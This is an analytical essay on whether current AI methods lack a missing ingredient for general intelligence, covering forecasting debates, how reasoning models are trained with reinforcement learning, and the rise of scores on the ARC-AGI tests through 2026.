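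Benson-Tilsen then argues that the successes of language models are weaker evidence of general intelligence than they look. When a person talks fluently about category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, we can safely infer that they can recognise its structures in new places and modify them. That inference fails for a model trained on vast amounts of text about the subject. Before language models existed, most people thought that fluent conversation required general intelligence. When machines began to converse, people concluded that the machines were surprisingly general, but they should also have concluded that conversation requires less general intelligence than they had thought. Benson-Tilsen calls this neglected correction the "missing update".

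This argument is sound as far as it goes, but people could also use it to explain away an unwelcome result. Lowering the requirements for a task after a machine has done it is legitimate only with some independent sign that the machine did it another way. Demski reported one in 2025. He found language models excellent as interactive textbooks on category theory, but they made basic mistakes when he asked them to apply it in a slightly unusual way. He had expected models this fluent to understand more. The argument depends on continuing to find evidence like this in newer models.

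Benson-Tilsen thinks current AI methods lack the ability to get ideas "originarily", meaning that the thinker is the source of the idea rather than copying it, even if others have already had it. A child mostly forms the concept of a chair by dealing with chairs and learns the word afterwards, whereas language models get their concepts from people who already have them. Their training data also contains little about how people find ideas, because mathematicians publish the finished proof and leave out the false starts and the small judgements that led them to abandon each one.

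Reinforcement learning partly addresses that last point. A model that attempts thousands of proofs produces its own false starts, and training reinforces the habits that help it recover from them. Demski similarly argued that a model could not keep improving at proofs by memorising them and would eventually have to invent abstractions while it reasoned.

Demski also objected that something can need several ideas without being a long way off. By the opposite reasoning, a bridge would be a long way off even while engineers were hard at work on it. He added that the leading companies had already changed their methods twice, by training chatbots on human feedback in 2022 and by training models to reason in 2024, and that they can try again whenever something fails. He also thought that AI might not need to be creative at first. If it could find, combine and implement every existing idea about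 AI, human researchers might supply the rest.

Benson-Tilsen replied that a forecast of a few years needs evidence that the gap is small and that the companies are working on the right part of it, and that progress in general shows neither. Doubling the number of horses makes a carriage pull more, but vehicles became far more powerful only because people invented engines. He also thought the recent rise in ability came from using up the stock of human text, which can happen only once. By the end of the exchange, Demski had lowered his probability of superintelligence by 2030 from at least 50% to about 30%.

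Benson-Tilsen does not know how many ideas are missing, and he holds the view that any are missing "not super strongly". In 2023 he gave AGI a 3% to 10% chance in the next 10 to 15 years and put the median at about 2075, but warned that these numbers were nearly made up. The part of his argument that later evidence can most easily overturn is his claim that there is no strong evidence that researchers already have most of the ideas they need.

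### Whether he should have to name a test

When Demski asked for concrete predictions, perhaps as a benchmark of analogies, Benson-Tilsen was reluctant. He thinks people often ask for tests in order to avoid understanding an idea that is still vague. He also thinks benchmarks are the wrong kind of test, because their tasks are nearly always short, easy to mark and similar to one another. He expects current methods to succeed at such tasks, so a high score would be about as likely if he is right as if he is wrong.

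That is a good reason to reject most benchmarks. It isn't a reason to reject every possible observation, and he did name three things that language models probably would not do "in the next few years":

- come up on their own with many mathematical concepts as interesting and relevant as those of human mathematicians
- do insightful science on their own
- perform as well as the models of the time with 300 times less training data

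He later thought the last figure should perhaps have been 1,000 or 3,000. He had in mind a model trained on ten times as many books as a well-read person has read by age 40.

The third prediction is easy to check. The first two depend on vague words such as "interesting" and "insightful", which makes the evidence weaker. Suppose real success at inventing concepts has a probability of 0.5 if scaling suffices and 0.05 on Benson-Tilsen's view, which gives a likelihood ratio of 10. If honest judges recognise a real success 80% of the time, but also announce one 20% of the time when there is none, the probability that they announce a success is 0.5 on the first view and 0.23 on the second. The ratio falls to about 2.2, so most of the evidence is lost through the judges' errors.

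Demski worried about a worse problem, that critics can always redefine "creativity" as whatever AI has not yet done, because any particular innovation can look obvious afterwards. He compared this to the "god of the gaps", the habit of crediting God with whatever science has not yet explained. He cited an experiment in which models trained only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could sometimes write out its code. Benson-Tilsen answered that this showed a model attaching a label to ideas it already had. He may be right, but nobody had agreed beforehand what such a result would show.

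In reply to a reader, Benson-Tilsen proposed a better test, which is to remove everything about angular momentum from a model's training data but keep the mathematics of momentum and rotation, then check whether the model can learn to reason about angular momentum from a few examples. He would be surprised if it could. He also told readers that he would think AGI was much closer if a model produced new concepts as good as a human scientist's, and at a similar rate, in a field that needed them. A panel of specialists could judge the concepts without knowing which came from a machine, provided both sides chose the panel in advance.

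His reluctance is therefore a reasonable complaint about benchmarks, and it protects the view from evidence only if he alone decides what counts as originality. A reader commenting on *Do confident short timelines make sense?* also saw a gap in the same models, but argued that originality was the wrong place to look for it. In the reader's view, the clearest weakness of language models in 2025 was getting things done, such as running a vending-machine business.

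### A missing idea may arrive soon

Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that current methods are not enough, but disputes the common inference that AGI is therefore far away. He thinks that depends on how large the missing idea is. He arranges the history of AI as a family tree, with neural networks in the 1950s, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) in 2017, and trained reasoning in 2024. AGI will probably build on some of these ideas. If it needs only an idea as large as the transformer, then the wait for the last such idea is some guide to the wait for the next.

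To turn this into numbers he uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something is as likely as not to last as long again as it has lasted already. If *a* years have passed since the last advance of a given size, one standard form of the law is:

probability of waiting more than *t* years = *a* / (*a* + *t*)

Nine years had passed since the transformer, so the median wait for another idea that large is nine more years, with a 25% chance of waiting less than three. For an idea as large as deep learning, the median is 16 years and the 25% point is a little over five. Alexander regards these as upper bounds because the field now has far more researchers and AI will increasingly help them. Companies could also scale up a new method quickly because they already own the computers.

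The same formula gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for another advance like the transformer, and the same chance of waiting more than 48 years for another like deep learning. The formula is a rough guide even on Alexander's own dates. In 2009, 42 years after the multi-layer perceptron, the previous advance on his list, it would have given deep learning about a 2% chance of arriving within a year.

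A bigger problem is that the calculation assumes only one idea is missing. Benson-Tilsen expects several, and work on some of them cannot begin until others are finished. If AGI needs two ideas in sequence, and the wait for each follows the nine-year formula, the chance of having both within three years is about 4% instead of 25%. The calculation also faces his objection to people who say "we just need X", which is that somebody may find only a weak version of X. For example, AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, but this self-play was much less rich than the play by which children learn.

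Alexander's second argument doesn't depend on Lindy's law. Companies have little reason to risk a new paradigm while scaling still works. If scaling stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while they try ideas they already have, and then progress to resume where it left off, at about the same rate. He concludes that extrapolating from language models is the best way to forecast AI, even if they are not the final paradigm.

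Byrnes had rejected this last step a year earlier, though he agrees that needing a new paradigm doesn't mean AGI is far off. He expects brain-like AI to look unimpressive until researchers understand the algorithm, and then to need perhaps only 0 to 30 person-years of further work to get from its first impressive results to superintelligence. On that view, the trend in language models can't be used to predict what the next paradigm will do. The lack of an impressive rival to language models isn't evidence against his view either, because he expects none to appear until shortly before superintelligence.

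Alexander's argument bears much more on when AGI will arrive than on whether current methods can reach it. If he is right that AGI requires one more idea as big as the transformer, the missing-ingredient hypothesis is true, even if someone finds that idea in 2029 and AI companies barely slow down.

### What each version rules out

Marcus is the only one of the six who listed tasks with a fixed deadline. Most of the others are better read as calling a result unlikely than impossible.

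| Critic and missing ingredient | Date of statement | What it rules out or makes unlikely | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus: symbolic structure | May 2022 | AI that manages three of his five tasks by 2029 | Success by systems that combine networks with symbolic tools |
| LeCun: world models learned from observation | January 2022 | A model of any size learning from text alone that an object moves with the table under it | Fluent language; AGI through deep learning of another kind |
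| Chollet: building new abstractions on the spot | June 2024 | Larger language models, with no search while answering, solving unfamiliar puzzles as people do | High scores on tasks that resemble the training data |
| Sutton: learning from experience and goals | September 2025 | Systems built on human text staying ahead of agents that learn from experience (no date given) | Success in mathematics |
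| Byrnes: brain-like learning | June 2025 | Language models reaching superintelligence or doing innovative science on their own | Very useful language models; a sudden jump from a new paradigm |
| Benson-Tilsen: originating concepts | July 2025 | Within a few years, models that originate many good mathematical concepts, do insightful science alone, or match 2025 models with at least 300 times less data | High scores on almost any benchmark |

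## Whether reasoning models were more scaling or a new ingredient

In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, the first widely used model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Believers in scaling and their critics both took o1 as support for their views. The believers thought OpenAI had found a more productive way to use compute, while the critics thought it had needed a new idea because larger pretraining runs were no longer enough.

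### How a reasoning model learns

OpenAI published o1's scores but little about its training. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and would place among the top 500 students in the US on AIME, a qualifying exam for the national Mathematical Olympiad. It attributed o1's performance to large-scale reinforcement learning, which taught the model to use its chain of thought productively.

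In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, and described its method in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). DeepSeek trained a preliminary model, R1-Zero, with the simplest version of the method, starting from a pretrained model and using no human examples of reasoning at this stage.

In each training step, the model receives 32 questions and writes 16 answers to each, with its reasoning first. A program checks the final answers, by comparing a number with the known solution or by running code against tests. The program also rewards the model for marking off its reasoning in the required format, but nothing grades the reasoning itself. The training algorithm then compares each answer with the others to the same question:

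advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the text of the right answers more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. It then repeats the process with new questions. If all 16 answers are wrong, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from that question.

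DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, producing about 5.3 million answers. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also became much longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches. R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so for R1, DeepSeek added several thousand examples of readable reasoning and further training on general requests.

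### Compute in a new place, or a new idea

The parts of this method were already familiar. Researchers had been prompting models to reason step by step since 2022, and reinforcement learning is decades old. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results* describes o1 as applying "let's think step by step" during both training and use, and infers that its training still depends on a fixed set of pretraining data.

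Later work suggests that pretraining and reinforcement learning are closely connected. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained small models on human chess games and then trained them by reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Models with lower loss after pretraining did better on puzzles after reinforcement learning, with rank correlations between 0.93 and 0.99. As the total training budget grew, the best share to give reinforcement learning also grew, from 5% to 32% for one model size. They found a similar pattern in a language model trained on mathematics. If this holds for the largest models, developers can treat reinforcement learning as another quantity to scale.

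The case for a new ingredient starts with signs that pretraining was yielding smaller gains. In November 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It scored 137.6 on Epoch AI's index, about five points below o1, which had come out ten weeks earlier. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 give a cleaner comparison because they share a pretrained base. V3, without the long reasoning, scored 133.1, and R1 scored 139.7. The difference is slightly more than the best non-reasoning models were gaining in a year.

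Pretraining had not stopped working, though. The best non-reasoning score on the index rose by 11 points between February 2024 and February 2025, after almost no change in the year before. Companies disclose little about how they make their models, so some of that rise may have come from reinforcement learning or from training on text written by reasoning models. The scores give less support to the claim that pretraining had stopped working than to the claim that reasoning gave a larger gain for the money.

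The gain took little compute, which counts in the critics' favor. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, argues that AI companies sped up progress with reinforcement learning while using only a fraction of their training compute on it, so progress depends less on compute than people had believed. The post also predicts that progress will return to its slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of training compute and companies can no longer increase it so quickly. The index showed no sign of a slowdown by June 2026, when its best score had risen by more than seven points in six months.

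### Where people had drawn the boundary

Whether o1 counts as scaling depends on what people meant by scaling before they saw it, and few had been precise. Gwern's 2020 hypothesis was about training larger networks on more varied data, which is a poor description of a model that learns from its own attempts after they are checked for correctness. Amodei's list of seven things that matter includes "an objective that can keep scaling", and a reward for correct answers would qualify. But Amodei was recalling a 2017 document in 2026, after he had seen how well reasoning models had done.

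In the summer of 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI Snake Oil, saw "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI". By scaling they meant larger models, more data and more training compute. They discussed self-play separately, as a method in which a system uses a lot of computation to produce good examples and then learns from them. They thought it might work for writing code, but expected it to bring large improvements in only a few subjects. By their definition o1 was not scaling, and its early strength in mathematics and programming was compatible with their forecast.

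Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, defined the existing approach much more broadly in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He forecast AGI from three trends: more compute, better algorithms and "unhobbling", his term for changes that let a model use abilities it already has. He suggested that a little reinforcement learning might be enough to teach models to plan and correct their own mistakes, which would let them use far more test-time compute. He therefore expected a model like o1 as the next step.

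The newsletter and the essays were written at about the same time and reached opposite conclusions about AGI, but both were compatible with o1, so its release did little to decide between them. Aschenbrenner deserves more credit for describing the method in advance, but his boundary was wide enough to include many other inventions.

### Whether the training creates ability

If reinforcement learning only helps a model use what it learned in pretraining, it is hard to call it a new source of intelligence. The best-known evidence for that view comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave models many tries at each problem, before and after reinforcement learning, and counted a problem as solved if any try succeeded. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each try, its chance of solving it at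 least once in *k* tries is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

In another example with invented numbers, a test has two problems, and the model solves each on 2% of tries before training. After training, it solves one on 90% of tries and the other on 0.1%, so its average success on a single try rises from 2% to 45%. With 256 tries, however, the untrained model has a 99% chance of solving each problem at least once. The trained model is certain to solve one but has a 23% chance of solving the other, for an average of 61%. Training has made the model far more reliable on a single try but reduced the range of problems it can solve.

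Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. Training raised its success rate on a single try from 10.2% to 28.3%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 tries fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a similarly trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23 that the original model had solved. Lucky guesses don't explain the result, because when the researchers read the original model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved, they usually found at least one valid solution. They also found the same pattern in programming, where passing all the tests by chance is almost impossible.

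Yue and colleagues also found an exception, a small model that learned from a stronger model's written reasoning and could then solve problems its base model could not. They left open whether much more reinforcement learning, or training in which a model acts and gets feedback over many turns, would have the same effect.

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for a case where reinforcement learning clearly taught a model something new. They adapted a 2010 computer game, in which players build factories that sort robots, into a programming language that no model had seen. The open model they started from solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 tries. Ordinary training also failed, because every attempt was wrong and so there was nothing to reward. They then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed until the model occasionally produced a full solution,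 and switched back to rewarding only complete success. For about 450 steps, the model still succeeded less than 1% of the time. Then its success rate jumped, and it ended up solving the whole set. They also cite ProRL, an experiment in which prolonged training expanded what a model could do on puzzles that its base model did poorly on.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can take a model well beyond what it could previously do in any practical number of tries. However, the gain required carefully staged training. In related tests with a simulated bouncing ball, trained models still struggled when a problem needed a qualitatively different approach.

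*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) questions the inference that Yue and colleagues drew from the drop at 256 tries. If a model gets at least one of eight training attempts right, its chance of solving that problem within 256 tries is already close to 100%. More training on the problem can't raise that figure, but it can make the model's answers less varied and so make it worse at other problems. Chen and colleagues tracked the problems that a model had failed in all 256 tries. Ordinary training made some of them solvable, but it made a larger number of other problems unsolvable within 256 tries. When they trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, by making the wrong answers less likely, the 256-try score rose above the untrained model's on the harder tests. The overall drop therefore comes partly from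 how developers choose training problems and is not a fixed limit of reinforcement learning.

A model may go from never solving a problem to usually solving it without learning a new skill. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, a 2026 paper, points out that the probability of completing a chain of steps falls exponentially with its length. If a solution takes 100 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it has less than a 1% chance of completing the solution even once in 256 tries. If its accuracy rises to 99% per step, it succeeds on more than a third of its tries. By ordinary standards the model has gained an ability, though it has only become more reliable at steps it could already do.

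Studies of the models' internals have produced mixed evidence on this question. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features related to reasoning that were inactive early in reinforcement learning and active by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed which answers a model gave but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally. These findings are compatible, since a model could gain a few new features while most of its knowledge stayed the same.

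Shen and colleagues found both effects in chess. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened good moves that were already likely. On hard puzzles, it also made some unlikely correct moves more likely, and sometimes reinforced wrong ones. But they counted a move as unlikely if its probability was below 5%, and a move with a 4% chance would almost certainly turn up in 256 tries. Many of the unlikely correct moves would therefore count as existing ability under the test that Yue and colleagues used.

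Qu (2026) reconciles these results most convincingly in *Primitives and Paths*, arguing that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the model can already do. If the model sometimes produces full solutions, reinforcement learning makes them more frequent. If it can do every part of a task but never combines them, reinforcement learning can teach the combination, but only once some complete solutions appear. If it can't do the parts, it needs other training first. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some that could reliably do every part learned nothing from reinforcement learning until they had seen a modest number of worked examples that combined the parts. Sun and colleagues had to give partial credit for much the same reason.

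All these experiments used models far smaller than the best-known reasoning models, and outsiders cannot repeat them on the leading companies' models without access to the versions from before reinforcement learning. Even a clear answer would have given both camps some support. If reinforcement learning only brings out abilities a model already has, then pretraining had produced more ability than anyone had measured, which supports the case for scaling. But it would also mean that human data limits what a model can reach, as Sutton and Benson-Tilsen suspect.

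### How far to change one's mind

How much reasoning models should change a person's beliefs depends on what that person had counted as the current paradigm. Before o1, someone might have thought of it as pretraining alone and given it a 50% chance of reaching general intelligence. Suppose a method outside pretraining that used little compute had a 30% chance of overtaking the best pretrained models if pretraining was enough, and a 60% chance if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio is then one half, so seeing such a method succeed should lower that person's confidence in pretraining alone from 50% to 33%.

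Someone who had already included reinforcement learning in the paradigm should move the other way, but not far. Large gains in mathematics and programming might have had a probability of 0.6 if the wider paradigm is enough and 0.4 if an ingredient is missing, since many critics had allowed for success in subjects where a program can check the answer. Those numbers, which are guesses, would raise a 50% belief that the wider paradigm is enough to 60%. One person could consistently make both changes. But someone who defended pretraining alone in 2023 and adopted the wider view after o1 can't fairly count o1 as a successful prediction.

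Even if reasoning counts as a missing ingredient, companies adopted it quickly. DeepSeek released R1 a little over four months after OpenAI first previewed o1, and by the end of March 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had overtaken o1 on Epoch AI's index. Companies could apply the new training to models they already had. This fits Alexander's expectation in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that a new idea would pick up where the old method left off.

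Copying an idea is much faster than finding one, however. More than two years passed between the first work on step-by-step prompting and o1, although the main parts were public. Reasoning was also unusually easy to add, since it needed no new kind of network and there were plenty of questions whose answers a program could check. How quickly companies adopted it is reasonable evidence of how they would treat the next good idea, but poor evidence of how long they might wait for one, because reasoning is a case where somebody did find the missing ingredient.

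## Tasks unlike those in training: the ARC-AGI tests

Reinforcement learning trains a model on the kinds of problem its developer can collect and check. A generally intelligent system would also have to handle kinds it has never practised. François Chollet built the ARC tests to measure how well machines do this, and the best models' scores have risen from near zero to near 100%.

### Intelligence as efficiency at learning

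By 2019 a computer program could beat any human player at Go, but it could do nothing else. That year, in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence, because a developer can produce almost any skill with enough practice data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Roughly, his formula divides how hard it was to generalise to a task by the prior knowledge and experience the system drew on, then averages the result over many tasks. If one system masters an unfamiliar game after 50 rounds and another needs five million, the first is much more intelligent by this measure, provided neither had built-in knowledge of the game.

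A fair comparison between people and machines therefore has to limit what both start with. The puzzles in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) require only what psychologists call core knowledge. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a basic grasp of objects, goals, simple geometry and counting. Each puzzle has its own rule and comes with only a few examples. Chollet also wanted the test puzzles to be new to a system's developers, who could otherwise work out the solutions themselves and write them into the program.

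### From coloured grids to games

One puzzle that Vahdati and colleagues reproduce has two solved examples. In each, the first grid contains red lines, and the second contains the same lines with cyan diamonds around them. The solver has to notice that the lines haven't moved, that each line runs through the middle of a diamond, and that the diamond's two halves match. It must also work out how large a diamond each line needs. It then receives a new grid of red lines and must draw the diamonds. Every cell has to be right, and the solver gets two attempts.

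Most puzzles in the original set, now called ARC-AGI-1, take one or two steps of reasoning, and people need about 30 seconds for each. ARC-AGI-2, which appeared in March 2025, has the same format, but many of its puzzles require applying several rules in sequence or a rule that changes with the context. These take people about five minutes each.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which now runs the tests, set up a small studio to invent them (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to find out by experiment and then plan a way to win. Later levels combine things learned in earlier ones. To keep the games from resembling each other, the studio checked whether one program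 could solve two of them while being at most half as long as two separate solutions.

Only moves count towards the score, however long the player thinks between them:

level score = (human moves / AI moves)²

"Human moves" is roughly the median number among testers who finished the level, and a cap limits the credit for using fewer. A model that needs twice as many moves as people scores 25% on that level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the total. A model that finished only the first level of every such game, in four times the human number of moves, would score 0.4%. A model that scores that low may still have learned something, and a modest gain in skill can raise the score a lot.

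The Foundation published 25 of the games. It keeps 55 secret to test companies' models over the internet and another 55 secret for a contest in which entries run offline. The secret games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

The Foundation considered a game for the test if at least two of the ten members of the public who tried it finished every level. When it says that people can solve 100% of the games, it is therefore describing the group rather than a typical person. Average results are lower. Vahdati and colleagues give averages for the two puzzle tests, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates one for the public games from the testers' logs. The table below includes all three averages.

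### How the scores rose

For years, making language models larger barely raised their scores on ARC-AGI-1. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024). In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 75.7% within a $10,000 limit on computing costs and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. OpenAI had trained it on the public training puzzles. Vahdati and colleagues put o3's cost at $4,500 a puzzle. A year after the o3 preview, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for about $12 a puzzle.

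Scores fell almost to zero on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues reported in May 2025 that o3 scored 3%, although ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* distinguishes the released o3 from the preview that had done so well. By December 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% in ARC Prize's tests, at $2.20 a puzzle. Two months later Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6%, at $13.62. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8% in November 2026.

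When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model was Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in early July 2026, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.2% for that model about two weeks later. In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, a standard one and a provider adapter. The standard harness is a minimal interface, the same for every company's model, and the model keeps only the notes it writes. The provider adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% with the adapter, at a cost of $19,000.

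GPT-6.2 Astra raised these scores to 70.3% and 100% in November. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score on the standard harness, 81.2%.

| Test | Launch | Early score | Best score by November 2026 | Average person | Time from launch to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 0% (GPT-3) | 98.5% | 77% (public puzzles) | About six years |
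| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3% (o3) | 95.8% | 60% | At most 16 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 81.2% standard, 100% adapter | 48% (public games, estimate) | Just over five months, with the adapter |

### Predictions and results

Chollet's claim that larger language models would not solve his puzzles has held up well. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that even the newest models in March 2026 did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 when they answered without reasoning first. This is good evidence that pretraining alone is not enough, but not evidence against the current paradigm as a whole, which includes reasoning.

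The Foundation's most precise prediction about ARC-AGI-3, that AI would need many more moves than people even in games it could solve, was wrong. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra finished 96% of levels in fewer moves than the human baseline, and on average it used about half as many. ARC Prize found that frontier models usually either don't understand how a game works or, once they do, play about as efficiently as people.

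This result is more informative than the score, because Chollet's definition measures efficiency. But his formula also counts the knowledge and experience a system had beforehand, while ARC Prize counts only the moves within a game. Astra and a person may learn a game in the same number of moves, but Astra was trained on far more text than anyone could read and had an unknown amount of practice at solving problems.

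In February 2026, Vahdati and colleagues drew firmer conclusions from a survey of 82 approaches to the tests. They found that scores were two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, whatever the method, and took this as a sign of a fundamental limit on combining known steps. The best models that month already fitted the pattern badly, since Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 96% on ARC-AGI-1 and 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 98.5% and 95.8%, so the conclusion no longer holds for these puzzles.

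The survey also suggested that companies might be masking the gap by spending more, because the best contest entry on limited hardware had scored only 24% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% in the 2026 contest, and the winner reached 91.25%. Vahdati and colleagues called interactive learning unsolved too, because of a 13% score in a six-game preview of ARC-AGI-3. It has since been solved for games with fixed rules and a definite way to win.

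The survey's finding that successful systems try an answer, check it and revise it still holds. The gap in cost, which the survey put at 20 to 40 times human effort, also remains. GPT-6 Astra's run with the adapter cost about $340 a game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each they completed. The survey's claim that reasoning remains tied to knowledge from training is harder to judge, because it depends on why the scores rose.

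### Why the scores rose so quickly

The Foundation believes that companies trained their models, deliberately or not, on many puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. A developer can have a model invent and solve new puzzles, check the solutions with a program, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of repetitions, the model would have practised almost every kind of puzzle. As evidence, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that Gemini 3, while solving a puzzle, referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. These are ARC's own codes, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This shows that Gemini had seen ARC data, but not how much of its score came from practice.

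Practice on ARC puzzles can raise a model's score substantially. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes a small network, trained from scratch on the puzzles alone, that solved 44% of ARC-AGI-1's public test puzzles and 7% of ARC-AGI-2's. Faisal mentions another small model, with 76 million parameters, that scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2. Neither model can do anything except ARC puzzles, so a high score from a system built for them is little evidence of general intelligence.

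Comparing models across the three tests gives another reason for doubt. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, both scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and were about two points apart on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, Sonnet scored 72.4% and Inkling 2.6%. ARC Prize doesn't list which harness each model used, and squaring the ratio of moves exaggerates differences in skill. Even so, a good score on the puzzles didn't guarantee that a model could learn an unfamiliar game.

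Another explanation is that models search through huge numbers of possible answers. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program that uses search, without any learning or a neural network, to solve 13% of ARC-AGI-2's public test puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Large-scale search may also have contributed to o3's first scores, since using 172 times as much compute raised its score by 12 points.

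Search explains the later scores less well. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) compressed an open model to run offline on four modest graphics processors, and it scored 87.2% on ARC-AGI-2. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, trying moves at random lowers the score. A model could still search through possible moves in its reasoning before acting. But when ARC Prize turned GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort down from the maximum to none, with the adapter in place, the score fell only from 98.6% to 96.7%.

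The choice of harness made a much bigger difference. The harness that ARC Prize used in July 2026 discarded a model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. Before launch, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had listed memory among the new capabilities that ARC-AGI-3 would require, but these two harness settings caused much of the model's apparent lack of memory.

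Some harnesses contain much more human help than this. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes one built by researchers who had seen a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (July 2026), Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. But anyone can study the public games while designing a harness, so a score of 99% on them is weak evidence of how well a model would do on unfamiliar games.

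Memory settings that a company offers to all its users are different, because nobody designed them for these games. Chollet accepts such settings as fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. People use models with a harness, so GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% is the better measure of what the current paradigm can do. The title of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the objection, but comparing 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% is misleading, because the harness changed as well as the model. With ARC Prize's own harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for eight weeks.

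Real adaptation must account for much of that rise. The studio invented the rules of the secret games, so a model had to learn them while playing. Astra's notes show some of this learning. It recorded where objects were, what each control did and which moves it planned, in a compact notation it made up for the game. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 had earlier written equations for how objects reflected. ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger reasoning.

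Adaptation and practice can both contribute to a model's performance. Someone who has played hundreds of puzzle games learns the next one faster but still has to learn it. If companies trained their models on similar games, the models may have learned how to approach games that come without instructions, and this skill might not carry over to an unfamiliar job or scientific field.

### What a cycle of failure and success is worth

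Models did badly at first on three new ARC tests, then passed all three, more quickly each time. A believer in scaling can attribute this to models becoming more adaptable. A sceptic can instead conclude that companies have become faster at preparing for whatever people measure, as the title of The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* suggests.

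The failures at launch are weaker evidence for a missing ingredient than they look. The Foundation looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI, and it would have little reason to launch a test that models could already pass. A low first score was therefore very likely under both hypotheses.

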